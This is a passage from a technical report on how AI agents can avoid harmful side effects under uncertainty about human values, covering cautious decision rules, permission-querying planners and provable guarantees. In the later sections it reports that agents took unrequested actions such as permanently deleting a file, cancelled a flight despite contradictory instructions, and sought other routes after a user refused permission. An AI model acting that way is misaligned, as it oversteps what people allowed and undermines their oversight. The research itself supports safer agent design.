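The salts and the bath water make up the worst 10 percent of cases, so the tail average is $(0.45 + 1)/0.10 = 14.5$. The average is 35 if the three candidates get equal weight, and the worst case is 100.

Under minimax regret, the robot chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smaller. If it kicks over the bucket for a gain of $g$, its largest possible regret is $100-g$. If it goes round and the water is ordinary, its regret is $g$. It therefore kicks over the bucket when $g$ is above 50.

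Now suppose the robot finds a handwritten note on the bucket, and the probabilities change to 50 percent for ordinary water, 10 percent for the salts and 40 percent for the bath water.

| Rule | Gain needed to kick the bucket | Gain needed after finding the note |
|---|---|---|
| Average by probability | 1.45 | 40.5 |
| Average of the worst 10 percent | 14.5 | 100 |
| Average with equal weights | 35 | 35 |
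| Minimax regret | 50 | 50 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 |

Before the robot finds the note, only averaging by probability permits the kick for a gain of 2, and only the strict worst case forbids it for a gain of 60. The tail average forbids the kick for the small gain and permits it for the large one, as one would want from a compromise.

The column for the note matters more, because it shows that under equal weights, minimax regret and the worst case, the robot treats an anonymous bucket the same way as one that carries strong evidence of being treasured. These rules use the list of candidates but not their probabilities, so evidence affects them only if it removes a candidate. Considering many value functions doesn't solve the bucket problem unless the rule also responds to how likely each one is.

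Equal weights also make the answer depend on how the designer writes the list. If the designer lists the widow's attachment twice, described slightly differently each time, the average rises from 35 to about 51. Value-neutral penalties had the same flaw, since they changed when somebody described the room more finely.

The strength $\beta$ matters less when protecting something requires only a small sacrifice. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues ran a version of their model in which two agents needed the same key at the same time. By returning it, the first agent lost one point and saved the other 90. Any strength between about 0.011 and 1 led the first agent to return the key after finishing its own work, so a designer could be off by a factor of up to 90 without changing the result. The strength matters more in the bucket example when the gain is near 14.5, because a small change in it reverses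 the tail-average decision.

### When some candidate forbids every action

Stuart Armstrong's objection to walking round every bucket applies fully to guarding against the strict worst case. If the set contains every conceivable value function and the agent measures losses against doing nothing, every action has a terrible worst case. Doing nothing has zero loss, so the agent does nothing.

A strict worst case can fail in the same way with a much smaller set of candidates. The worst-case reward counts every candidate with a probability above zero, even if that probability is one in a billion. If a single candidate assigns an enormous loss to crossing the pool, the robot will stay out of it, even if the designer included that candidate by mistake.

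In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein had already suggested restricting the set as a remedy. They would have the AI, or some other superintelligence, select a class of utility functions that probably contains the ones people actually have. They would then add others in case of unforeseen loopholes, and exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI was switched on. Otherwise, a function that assigns great value to the AI staying off would rule out everything the AI did.

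In a comment on Armstrong's bucket post, Michael Cohen proposed looking for high-level features that would make people's behaviour seem to follow simple goals. The agent would penalize irreversible changes to those features only. The exact arrangement of water molecules would probably not be one of them, since nobody's behaviour depends on it. The widow's bucket might be included if she had carried it carefully from house to house, but if it had merely stood in a cupboard, her behaviour might not show that she treasured it.

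Restricting the set of candidates works only if the right value function stays in it. A rule that removes strange-looking candidates will remove some real attachments, because many things people treasure look strange to others. A probability cutoff can also fail, because its result depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the cutoff is 1 percent and the possibility that the bath water matters has a probability of 1.6 percent. The agent keeps this possibility if it is a single candidate, but discards it if it is split into two variants of 0.8 percent each.

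The tail average avoids this problem, because splitting a candidate into variants with the same loss doesn't change the tail. It also limits how much an implausible candidate can affect the result. The average over the worst 10 percent is the highest average loss possible from reweighting the candidates, if no probability rises more than tenfold and the total stays at one. In the original bucket example, this reweighting gives 10 percent to the bath water and 90 percent to the salts, for an average loss of 14.5, as before. The rule therefore protects against underestimating each probability by a factor of up to ten, but not against omitting a candidate.

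A one-in-a-billion candidate with a loss of 100 adds at most 0.000001 to this penalty. It would need a loss of 200 million to add 2. The tail average therefore removes the veto only if losses have a reasonable upper limit. But a limit also reduces the weight of real catastrophes, so the designer has to set it high enough to cover the worst outcomes that seem credible.

Chaotic side effects paralyze the agent less than the earlier weather example might suggest. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for a different candidate and swings the election. They count this as low impact, because many small events could have swung such a close election and the AI could not have predicted the result. A value function is an expectation, so consequences that are equally likely to help or harm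 cancel before the agent compares anything. If the agent can predict the effect of the apricots, that effect does not cancel.

### Losses that add up

An ordinary action affects many features that nobody has modeled. Suppose crossing a garden disturbs 100 small features, and each disturbance is equally likely to harm the owner by 1 or benefit her by 1, independently of the others. If the robot averages the worst 10 percent of outcomes for each feature separately and adds the results, the penalty is 100. If it first adds the effects under each value function and then averages the worst 10 percent of the totals, the penalty is about 17.5, because good and bad effects partly cancel. If crossing the garden brings a gain of 30, the robot will cross under the second method but not the first.

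| Features disturbed | Worst cases added separately | Worst 10 percent of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 17.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 175 |

Applying a strict worst case to the total doesn't help if the set of candidate value functions includes every combination of signs. One candidate will then make all 100 disturbances bad, even though the chance of that is about one in $10^{30}$. The compromise therefore has to combine features before applying caution, and give little weight to such unlikely combinations.

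The cancellation depends on the features' values being independent of each other. If the 100 features are flowers in one bed, an owner who minds losing one probably minds losing all of them. The loss in the worst 10 percent of cases is then 100, and the higher penalty is right. Less also cancels if side effects are bad on average, as Amodei and colleagues expect. If the average loss is 0.1 per feature, disturbing 10,000 features has an expected loss of 1,000 before the agent adds any caution, so a risk-neutral agent would hesitate too.

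Armstrong and Levinstein favor using many features for a different reason. They suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the brightness of the South Pole at night, and requiring their probabilities to stay almost the same whether or not the AI is on. Each added constraint makes it harder for a powerful AI to find a loophole, because it has to satisfy all of them at once. The constraints must also make it harder for an agent to find a harmless way to do its job. That drawback may be acceptable for a machine that could take over the world, but a garden robot needs a shorter list of features.

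### Values without a common unit

All the rules in the bucket example compare a loss of 5 under one candidate with a loss of 100 under another. If the first candidate's losses were in pence and the second's in pounds, this comparison would be meaningless. Rewriting the 5 as 500 would make the salts the worst case and raise the average loss from 1.45 to 46.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains why there is no automatic conversion between different value scales. A person's choices can show that one difference in value is twice another for that person, but not that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. The article examines ways of putting different people's values, or different moral theories, on a common scale by equalizing some statistic, such as the range from best to worst. It tentatively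 argues for equalizing the variance, which measures how widely the values are spread.

Equalizing the range within a single decision would fail badly in the bucket example, because the salts' range of 5 and the bath water's range of 100 would both be rescaled to a loss of 1. The article shows that any such method applied one decision at a time can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. The article therefore argues for normalizing over all the decisions an agent might face.

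Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapted this idea to agents that act over many steps. Each moral theory has its own value function $Q_i$ and a probability $C_i$ of being right, and the agent chooses the action that maximizes

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\bar Q_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\bar Q_i(s)$ is the theory's average value over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, the square root of its variance averaged over the situations the agent encounters. Changing a theory's units no longer affects its influence. In practice, a tiny constant is added to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

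For rare attachments, this correction can go too far. Suppose one candidate assigns value only to the bucket, which matters in one of 10,000 situations, where kicking it causes a loss of 100. Another assigns a loss of 5 to the wrong choice in every situation. With two actions available each time, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.5, and dividing by them changes the losses to 200 and 2. The bucket now counts 100 times as much as the other loss instead of 20 times. If the bucket loss had been 1 instead of 100, its normalized value would still be 200. Variance normalization therefore gives a weak attachment to one rare object the same influence as a strong one, which makes the veto problem worse.

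Ecoffet and Lehman also tried voting, in which each theory has a fixed voting budget to use for or against actions. This avoids comparing the theories' units directly, but they found that a theory's influence may not grow when the stakes are higher under that theory. Voting can also miss a good compromise if no theory ranks it first. Both flaws matter here because a robot that ignores the stakes can't distinguish a treasured bucket from a mildly useful one, and going round the bucket is often the compromise.

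When the possible value functions are guesses about one designer, the stated objective offers a simpler solution. If developers have established that Alice dislikes each extra step by about the same amount under every plausible objective, the agent can express all losses in steps. A loss of 100 then means that Alice would accept 100 extra steps to save the bucket. People can judge this more easily than they can assign an abstract value to a bucket. Steps work less well for comparing losses across people, because an extra step matters more to somebody in a hurry. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight the agent gives each person, but say that suitable weights may be hard to find.

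### When doing nothing does harm

If a penalty is measured against inaction, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Suppose a house fire on the far side of the pool will reduce value by 1,000 under every candidate, and the stated objective doesn't mention fires. If the robot does nothing, it incurs no penalty, because the house also burns in the reference case. If it kicks the bucket on its way to put out the fire, it incurs a penalty for the bucket and gets no reward for saving the house. The robot therefore has a reason to let the house burn, although this is far worse than kicking the bucket under every candidate.

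A bad default can also let damage go unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have been lost in the crash. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one without knowing the task.

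Minimax regret handles the fire better because it compares the robot's result with the best it could have achieved. Standing still has a regret of about 1,000 under every candidate. But the same comparison made minimax regret send a robot across lava that might be very valuable, so the rule gives up some protection against unmodeled features. The average and worst-case rewards take another approach, rewarding good final states instead of penalizing losses. In one kitchen experiment, an agent with the average reward took an extra step to turn on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps.

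An agent that earns credit for helping also has a reason to interfere. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, Alice loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden. An agent that weights her interests equally with its own walks around it. An agent that weights them ten times as heavily gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take a longer route too. At that weight, keeping Bob out is worth about 200 points to the agent, so it calculates that the fence is worth building. Whether it should control where Bob walks depends on who is entitled to decide, and the value functions don't include that information.

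If the reward arrives only at the end of the task and is likely to be negative, the agent also has an incentive never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an agent with the average reward will finish if every step is penalized, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and finishing is always possible. The proof doesn't rule out an incentive to delay for a while.

An agent could handle inaction by using two reference points. It could measure most side effects against an ordinary default and separately count harms, such as a fire, that it should prevent under nearly all candidate value functions. This would keep it from guessing at improvements whose value is disputed. It would still need enough evidence to recognize which harms to prevent, and somebody would have to decide how large a harm justifies acting without a request.

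### What the agent still has to know

Rough values are sometimes enough to apply the tail average. In the original bucket example, it forbids a kick for a gain of 2 whether the bath water is worth 20, 100 or 10,000, and permits a kick for a gain of 60 as long as the bath water is worth less than 555. Decisions near the boundary between the two require more precise evidence. For a gain of 20, the tail average permits the kick when the chance of bath water is 1 percent but forbids it at 2 percent.

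Even the easy decisions require some knowledge of people. The candidate value functions must include one on which somebody values the water highly, their probabilities must be right to within the factor that the tail allows for, and the losses must be in comparable units. The agent also needs to know whose later plans are at stake and what those people can do. This knowledge is less than a complete account of their values, but a uniform distribution doesn't provide it.

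Some of the knowledge could be general. A designer might learn from many households that people usually want their photographs kept and rarely mind a rearranged pile of gravel. With that evidence, the robot would be careful with photographs but still willing to move gravel. The evidence wouldn't protect an unmarked bucket of bath water, though. If one such bucket in 10,000 holds bath water and the rest hold tap water, the average loss over the worst 10 percent is 0.1, and the robot will kick over any of them for a gain of 2. Protecting the widow's bucket without protecting the other 9,999 requires evidence about that particular bucket.

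## Asking before changing a feature

A bucket's owner can usually say in one sentence whether the water in it matters. In the earlier example, the water was ordinary with a probability of 90 percent, and losing it did 1.45 units of harm on average. Suppose that kicking the bucket over gains 5 units. A robot that judges actions by their average outcome in the worst 10 percent of cases leaves the bucket alone and gains nothing. If it asks first, it can kick the bucket over when the water is ordinary, for an average gain of 4.5. A risk-neutral robot would kick it over without asking, for an average gain of 3.55, so asking would add only 0.95.

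Asking is worth much more to the cautious robot, but it can't use its cautious rule to decide whether to ask. In the worst 10 percent of cases the water does matter, so asking gains the robot nothing and bothers the owner.

### Free, locked and unknown features

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, designed a planner that can ask the user whether it may change a feature. The agent sorts features into three groups. It may change the free features, such as its own position, and must never change the locked ones, such as a priceless vase. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. This is an extreme form of worst-case planning, since no gain can justify changing an unknown feature without the user's approval.

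To find the best plan under this rule, the agent solves a linear program:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s'\mid s,a) + \delta(s',s_0) \;\text{ for every } s',$$

$$x(s,a) = 0 \;\text{ wherever } s \text{ differs from } s_0 \text{ in a locked or unknown feature.}$$

Here $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $T$ is the transition function. The first constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it arrives there, with $\delta$ adding one arrival for the starting state $s_0$. The second constraint keeps the agent out of every state in which it has changed something without permission. It applies at every moment, so the agent can't open an unknown door even if it closes it again afterward.

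The resulting plan may be very slow, or there may be no plan. The agent could then ask about every unknown feature, but few users would tolerate that many questions.

### Features that never need a question

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot in the corner of an office has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. The robot could also go through an open door, push box b1 aside and open door d2. Pushing box b2 aside instead takes longer, and going round all the boxes before opening d2 takes longest. The office also contains a third box, b3, and another closed door, d3. The robot doesn't know whether the user minds a dirty carpet, a moved box or an opened door.

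A feature is worth asking about only if the best plan would change it under some set of answers. To find these features, the robot first plans as if the user allowed everything, and gets the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and gets the route past b1 and through d2, which adds b1 and d2 to its list. Locking the carpet and b1 produces the route past b2. Locking the carpet and both boxes produces the long route around them, and locking the carpet and d2 leaves no route.

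The list now contains the carpet, b1, b2 and d2, and it stops growing. There are 16 possible combinations of locked and unlocked features, but the robot solves only five planning problems, because those results also cover the other 11. If only b2 is locked, for example, the carpet route is still best.

Box b3 and door d3 never appear on the list. The best plan leaves both alone whatever the user allows or forbids, so no answer about them could change what the robot does. This holds only for the present task. The robot would need to ask about d3 if the user next wanted something from behind it. In the worst case, the number of planning problems doubles with each relevant feature, but irrelevant features don't add to it.

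### Choosing what to ask

Suppose the robot already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most $k$ features. It picks the question with the smallest maximum regret. Let $\Phi(\pi')$ be the unknown features that a plan $\pi'$ changes, and let $V(F)$ be the value of the best plan that changes no unknown features outside the set $F$. The maximum regret of asking about the set $q$ is

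$$\text{MR}(q) = \max_{\pi'}\big[\,V^{\pi'} - V(q \cap \Phi(\pi'))\,\big],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the plans from the search that change at most $k$ unknown features. In effect, an opponent picks the plan that the robot will most regret not having asked about, and makes the user approve exactly the features which that plan needs.

Suppose the user has already allowed the robot to open d2, and the four routes take 8, 11, 12 and 15 steps. The robot can safely take the 15-step route. If it asks only about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids it but would have allowed the robot to move b1. The robot then walks 15 steps instead of 11.

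| Question about | Most regrettable missed route | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| carpet | past b1 | 4 |
| b1 | across the carpet | 7 |
| b2 | across the carpet | 7 |
| carpet and b1 | past b2 | 3 |
| carpet and b2 | past b1 | 4 |
| b1 and b2 | across the carpet | 7 |

Here the robot uses minimax regret only to choose which question to ask the user. Planning with it could send the robot across lava, but a badly chosen question only wastes the user's time, because the robot still won't change anything she hasn't approved. The robot can therefore use quick approximations to choose questions without becoming less safe.

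To avoid checking every possible question, the algorithm starts with one, finds the opponent's plan, adds that plan's features to a list of candidates, and repeats until the list stops growing. In one layout with a long row of carpets, it finds the best pair after considering only three carpets, but in another layout it has to evaluate every pair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets, any of which the user might want kept clean. The robot received no penalty for walking on carpet and a penalty of up to 1 for other cells, so permission to cross a carpet could help it. The algorithm always found a question as good as the one an exhaustive search found. The paper reports the results only as charts, where running times go up to 60 seconds and the exhaustive search stops at questions about three features. A greedy method, which builds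 its question around the most valuable plans, did about as well for very small questions but worse for larger ones. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. Every method did well when it could ask about nearly all of them.

### When every plan needs permission

At the start of the office example, the robot has no safe plan, because every route to the switch either crosses the carpet or goes through d2. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with this case. The robot in that paper starts with a probability, for each change, that the user will allow it. It then asks about one feature at a time and tries to use as few questions as possible to find a safe plan or prove that none exists.

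Suppose two routes go through the same door, and then one crosses a rug while the other requires moving a box. The user allows the door with probability 0.5, and the rug and the box with probability 0.6 each. A robot that pursues the most promising route asks about the rug or the box first, because the user is more likely to allow those, and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes and ends the search.

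To find such questions quickly, the robot lists what each route needs, {door, rug} and {door, box}. It also lists the smallest groups of features that would close every route if the user forbade the whole group, {door} and {rug, box}. A safe plan exists once the user has allowed something in every blocking group, and no safe plan exists once she has forbidden something on every route. The robot scores each feature by its expected progress towards both outcomes:

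$$P(\text{yes}) \times \text{share of blocking groups containing it} \;+\; P(\text{no}) \times \text{share of routes needing it}.$$

The door scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, while the rug and the box score 0.5 each. A second score, which takes longer to compute, also estimates how many questions will remain. It works better when a refusal is very likely. If the chance of a yes is 0.9 for the door but 0.1 for the rug and the box, the first score ranks the door first, which leads to 2.71 questions on average. The second ranks the rug and the box first, because no more questions would be needed if both were refused, and the average falls to 2.09.

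In 6-by-6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, using either score kept the number of questions close to the smallest possible, which averaged no more than about three. Computing the best question exactly took 41 seconds with 14 carpets, because there can be $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, combinations of allowed, forbidden and unanswered features. Using either score took less than 12 seconds. In a larger grid with 40 carpets, the robot still needed an average of at most about nine questions.

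### What permission doesn't cover

Both planners assume that someone has given the agent a list of features that the user understands. An unknown feature here is one that the agent can name but has no instructions about. The linear program has no constraint to lock a feature that is missing from the list, so the robot will change that feature without asking. The locking rule handles only the mildest of the three ways a feature can go unmodeled, in which the agent can detect the feature but has no evidence of its value.

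Features can also depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who lets the robot leave inner doors open as long as the outer doors stay shut, and one who lets it move boxes a short distance. Each such condition multiplies the possible questions. The robot can simplify by being stricter than necessary, for example by always closing doors again, or by asking about one box if it knows the same answer applies to all. If the user in the office example might want door d2 closed again afterwards, the greedy method uses one of its two questions to ask about that. The minimax-regret method asks about the carpet instead, because closing the door takes only one step.

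A yes or no also doesn't show how much the user minds. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) object that these agents need to know beforehand what side effects they might have, and that they give up when they can't avoid those effects. If keeping a rug clean makes a delivery take ten times as long, the user may prefer some dirt on the rug. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, then minimizes that penalty within a limit on how much worse the agent may do its job.

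Learning the penalty takes far more answers. On 15-by-15 grids, an agent that asked people to approve or reject randomly chosen actions significantly reduced side effects with 500 samples. Among other kinds of feedback, corrections need constant supervision, and demonstrations give the agent no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) reduces the burden by letting the robot choose both where to ask and what form each question takes. The robot considers how much effort an answer requires and how likely the person is to give one. But it starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, so it may keep treating anything its questions miss as harmless. Under the locking rule, a listed feature that the robot hasn't asked about stays protected.

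### Asking designers to compare reward functions

An agent can also ask about the objective as a whole. In Active Inverse Reward Design, by Mindermann and colleagues, the agent shows the designer a small set of reward functions and asks which would produce the best behaviour on the training map. It then updates its posterior as in inverse reward design.

Asking the designer to choose from a small set of reward functions can reveal more than letting her choose freely, because the set can leave out the ones she likes best. The designer of the flight-booking assistant had shown only that a nonstop flight for \$7 was best. If she then chooses between two reward functions that ignore stopovers, one that picks a \$6 overnight flight and one that picks an \$8 daytime flight, her answer shows whether avoiding a night in the air is worth \$2 to her.

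The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

$$H[\text{answer}] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[H[\text{answer} \mid r^*]\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and $r^*$ is the true objective. The best question is one whose answer the agent can't predict but the designer knows. If the agent gives two answers even odds and the designer is certain, the question yields one bit. If the designer would also have to toss a coin, it yields nothing.

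Mindermann and colleagues tested this on sets of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on 10-by-10 grids with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. They gave the agent up to a million possible true objectives and asked 20 questions per run. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen questions did substantially better than random ones. A second kind of question, in which the designer sets the weight of one feature while the others stay fixed, also worked well. All the designers were simulated, and the agent was given their error rate.

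This method can't learn about lava if the training map has none. A question about lava's weight then has an expected information gain of zero, so the system never asks it.

Liampas therefore had the agent ask about the environments it encounters while working. The agent groups these environments into batches, asks the designer the same question separately for each environment in a batch, and carries its posterior over to the next batch. Until it has the answers, it uses a cautious planner. With a single environment, performance approached the optimum after about 50 answers, but the agent never fully identified the true reward function. With batches of five or ten environments, it fully identified it after 10 to 30 answers. Asking for one overall answer per batch took less work, but the posterior did not settle on any reward function.

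When each of six batches introduced new features, the agent needed about 40 answers. At ten answers per batch, it had these by the end of the fourth batch, before the last features appeared. This is probably because it was choosing from a fixed set of complete reward functions. Once the early answers had identified one of them, that function also supplied weights for features the agent hadn't yet seen. A real designer's opinion of lava doesn't follow from her opinion of grass, so the result probably understates how many questions new features require.

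### Agents that have to notice the gap

An agent built on a language model usually has no list of unknown features, so it has to notice that something is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated colleague. Four models solved 67 to 91 percent of the tasks within three tries when given all the information, but 1 to 39 percent when they had to ask for what was missing. They asked about only 14 to 61 percent of the gaps, and at best 57 percent of their questions were relevant.

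Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for relevant questions, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, even in the domain it hadn't trained on. Exploration also helped on the database tasks, where the best model found 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11 percent when it had only the written task.

These tasks test whether an agent asks for missing information, not whether it takes more care before an irreversible step. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that care. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, in which the agent should complete one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models held back correctly in 58.5 percent of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8 percent of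 those that only involved looking things up, so the prospect of a lasting change didn't make them more careful.

Seven models also cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74 percent of the failures came after the agent had seen it. The models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

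An agent that asks may still ask at the wrong time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 study of more than 6,000 runs, supplied clarifications at fixed points in long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of the work, while details about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. Any clarification after the midpoint made agents do worse than if they had never asked. But an agent often has to explore before it knows what to ask, as the database tasks show. Zhang and colleagues' planner avoids this conflict by working out the consequences of its routes before it moves, which requires an accurate model of its surroundings.

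### People who say yes

All of these methods need answers that reflect what people want. If a user mistakenly allows 5 percent of the changes she would object to, and the agent asks about ten of them, it has a 40 percent chance of getting permission for at least one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, including the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second decided only on those that a model had flagged, and a third set standing rules beforehand.

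| | Approve each action | Model flags actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Permanent deletion approved when asked | 35% | 36% | 59% |

The people with standing rules could have forbidden deletions altogether, but they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then mostly said yes. Not every yes was a mistake, since people may welcome an action they didn't request. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The people also had nothing real at stake. Even so, more than a third of those who had to approve every action let the agent permanently delete a file unrelated to their request.

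Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when in a hurry. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult. This would direct people's limited attention to the changes where careless approval could do lasting damage.

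The study also notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user refuses permission. For Zhang and colleagues' robot, a refusal means it must leave the carpet unchanged on every route. If a refusal blocks only one command for deleting a file, an agent may still be able to delete the file with another.

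## What can be proved about a pessimistic agent

People sometimes approve changes they would object to on reflection, so it matters what an agent can guarantee without asking them. Most of the evidence for cautious planning comes from small grid worlds, but a proof can cover untested situations as long as its assumptions hold there.

### No worse than doing nothing

The simplest guarantee has a very short proof. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the agent's set of candidate value functions, let $V(\pi)$ be the value of plan $\pi$ under candidate $V$, and write $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. The agent picks the plan with the largest worst-case gain over doing nothing:

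$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{V\in\mathcal{C}}\big[V(\pi)-V(\varnothing)\big].$$

Doing nothing is one of the available plans, and its gain over itself is zero under every candidate. The chosen plan's smallest gain is therefore at least zero. If the true value function $V^*$ is in the set, then

$$V^*(\hat\pi)-V^*(\varnothing)\;\ge\;\min_{V\in\mathcal{C}}\big[V(\hat\pi)-V(\varnothing)\big]\;\ge\;0,$$

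so the agent can't leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. The agent doesn't need to know which candidate is true. But an agent that never moves satisfies the guarantee too, and a large enough set of candidates will keep the agent from ever moving.

The guarantee is weaker for an agent that weighs its stated reward against a penalty. Let the penalty be $\beta$ times the largest loss under any candidate objective. Doing nothing brings no stated gain and no penalty, so the agent acts only if its stated gain $g$ is at least $\beta$ times that loss. The true loss is then at most $g/\beta$.

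The agent usually can't be certain that its set contains the true value function. If the set contains it with probability $1-\delta$, the guarantee holds with at least that probability. Suppose robots in 20 unrelated homes each use a set with a 95 percent chance of containing the right value function. The chance that all 20 sets do is 36 percent, and the proof places no limit on the damage in the homes where the set is wrong.

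The tail average gives a similar guarantee for a single decision. The average loss over the worst 10 percent of cases is at least the loss at the 10 percent cutoff. A robot that acts only when its gain exceeds this average therefore has at most a 10 percent chance of losing more than it gains.

These guarantees also hold only if the agent's world model is accurate. If a robot wrongly predicts that a shelf can bear a vase's weight, the plan to move the vase there may score well under every candidate objective, and the vase will still break. The agent can allow for such errors by pairing each candidate objective with a possible world model and taking the minimum over all the pairs. The same proof then applies, provided the set includes the true objective paired with an accurate world model.

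Doing nothing must also be acceptable. If the agent driving on a winding road does nothing, it can crash, so a plan that is no worse than doing nothing may still be as bad as a crash.

The agent also has to keep its original reference point when it replans. Suppose a robot moves a plant to the floor to clean a table, planning to put it back afterward. The table below gives the value of each way to continue, compared with never having touched the plant.

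| Next step | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant on the floor | −10 | −1 |
| Put it back | +1 | +1 |
| Throw it on the compost | −5 | +5 |

If the robot now measures gains against leaving the plant on the floor, putting it back gains 11 or 2, and composting it gains 5 or 6. The worst-case rule picks composting, because its smaller gain is 5, compared with 2 for putting the plant back. If the first objective is true, the owner ends up 5 worse off than if the robot had never started. A robot that still compared its options with the original situation would put the plant back.

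### What a sample leaves out

The robots in Lavaland planned with a sample of objectives from their posterior, and the true objective is almost never exactly one of the samples. With linear rewards, it doesn't have to be. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference in feature counts between a plan and doing nothing, so that the gain under weights $w$ is $w^{\top}\Delta\phi$. If the true weights are a weighted average of the samples, $w^* = \sum_i \lambda_i w_i$, then

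$$w^{*\top}\Delta\phi = \sum_i \lambda_i\, w_i^{\top}\Delta\phi \;\ge\; \min_i\, w_i^{\top}\Delta\phi \;\ge\; 0.$$

The guarantee covers every objective in the convex hull of the samples, which is the set of all such averages. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the samples. Suppose all objectives assign a penalty of 1 to each step but disagree about the weights on 50 unmodeled features. If the true weights lie outside the hull, then some combination of steps and changes to the features has no loss under any sample but has a loss under the true objective. The robot may or may not find a plan that produces that combination.

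A result in geometry, Wendel's theorem of 1962, gives the chance that the hull of a random sample contains the centre of the distribution. For $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions, from a distribution symmetric about that centre, the chance is

$$1-\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out that the subtracted part equals the chance of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With 100 samples in 50 dimensions, this is the chance of at most 49 heads in 99 tosses, which is exactly one half. With 50 samples there are only 49 tosses, so the chance of at most 49 heads is 1 and the hull never contains the centre. The application to sampled objectives is this report's own.

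| Samples, with 50 unmodeled features | Chance that the hull contains the centre |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 1% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 120 | 97% |
| 150 | over 99.99% |

If the distribution of weights is centred on zero, the centre represents a designer who doesn't care about any of the 50 features. Even then, 50 samples are too few, because some combination of changes always counts as an improvement under all 50. The robot might spend many steps making changes that don't matter to the designer.

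*Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a proof that no continuous distribution can exceed Wendel's figure. The hull of 100 samples therefore contains the true weights at most half the time, wherever they lie. Unusual preferences need far more samples. If only one sample in 1,000 is as extreme as the true weights in some direction, the bounds proved in the paper imply that an even chance of the hull containing the true weights takes between 500 and 151,000 samples.

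A stricter rule needs fewer samples. The robot could take the lowest sampled weight for every feature its plan increases and the highest for every feature it decreases, even if these weights come from different samples. The guarantee then holds if each true weight lies between the lowest and highest sampled weights for that feature. If the weights are independent and the true ones are at the centre of their distributions, 10 samples give ranges that contain all 50 true weights 91 percent of the time. The disadvantage, as in the ice-and-ash example, is that the robot also prepares for combinations of bad weights that no single objective contains.

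### Events that have never happened before

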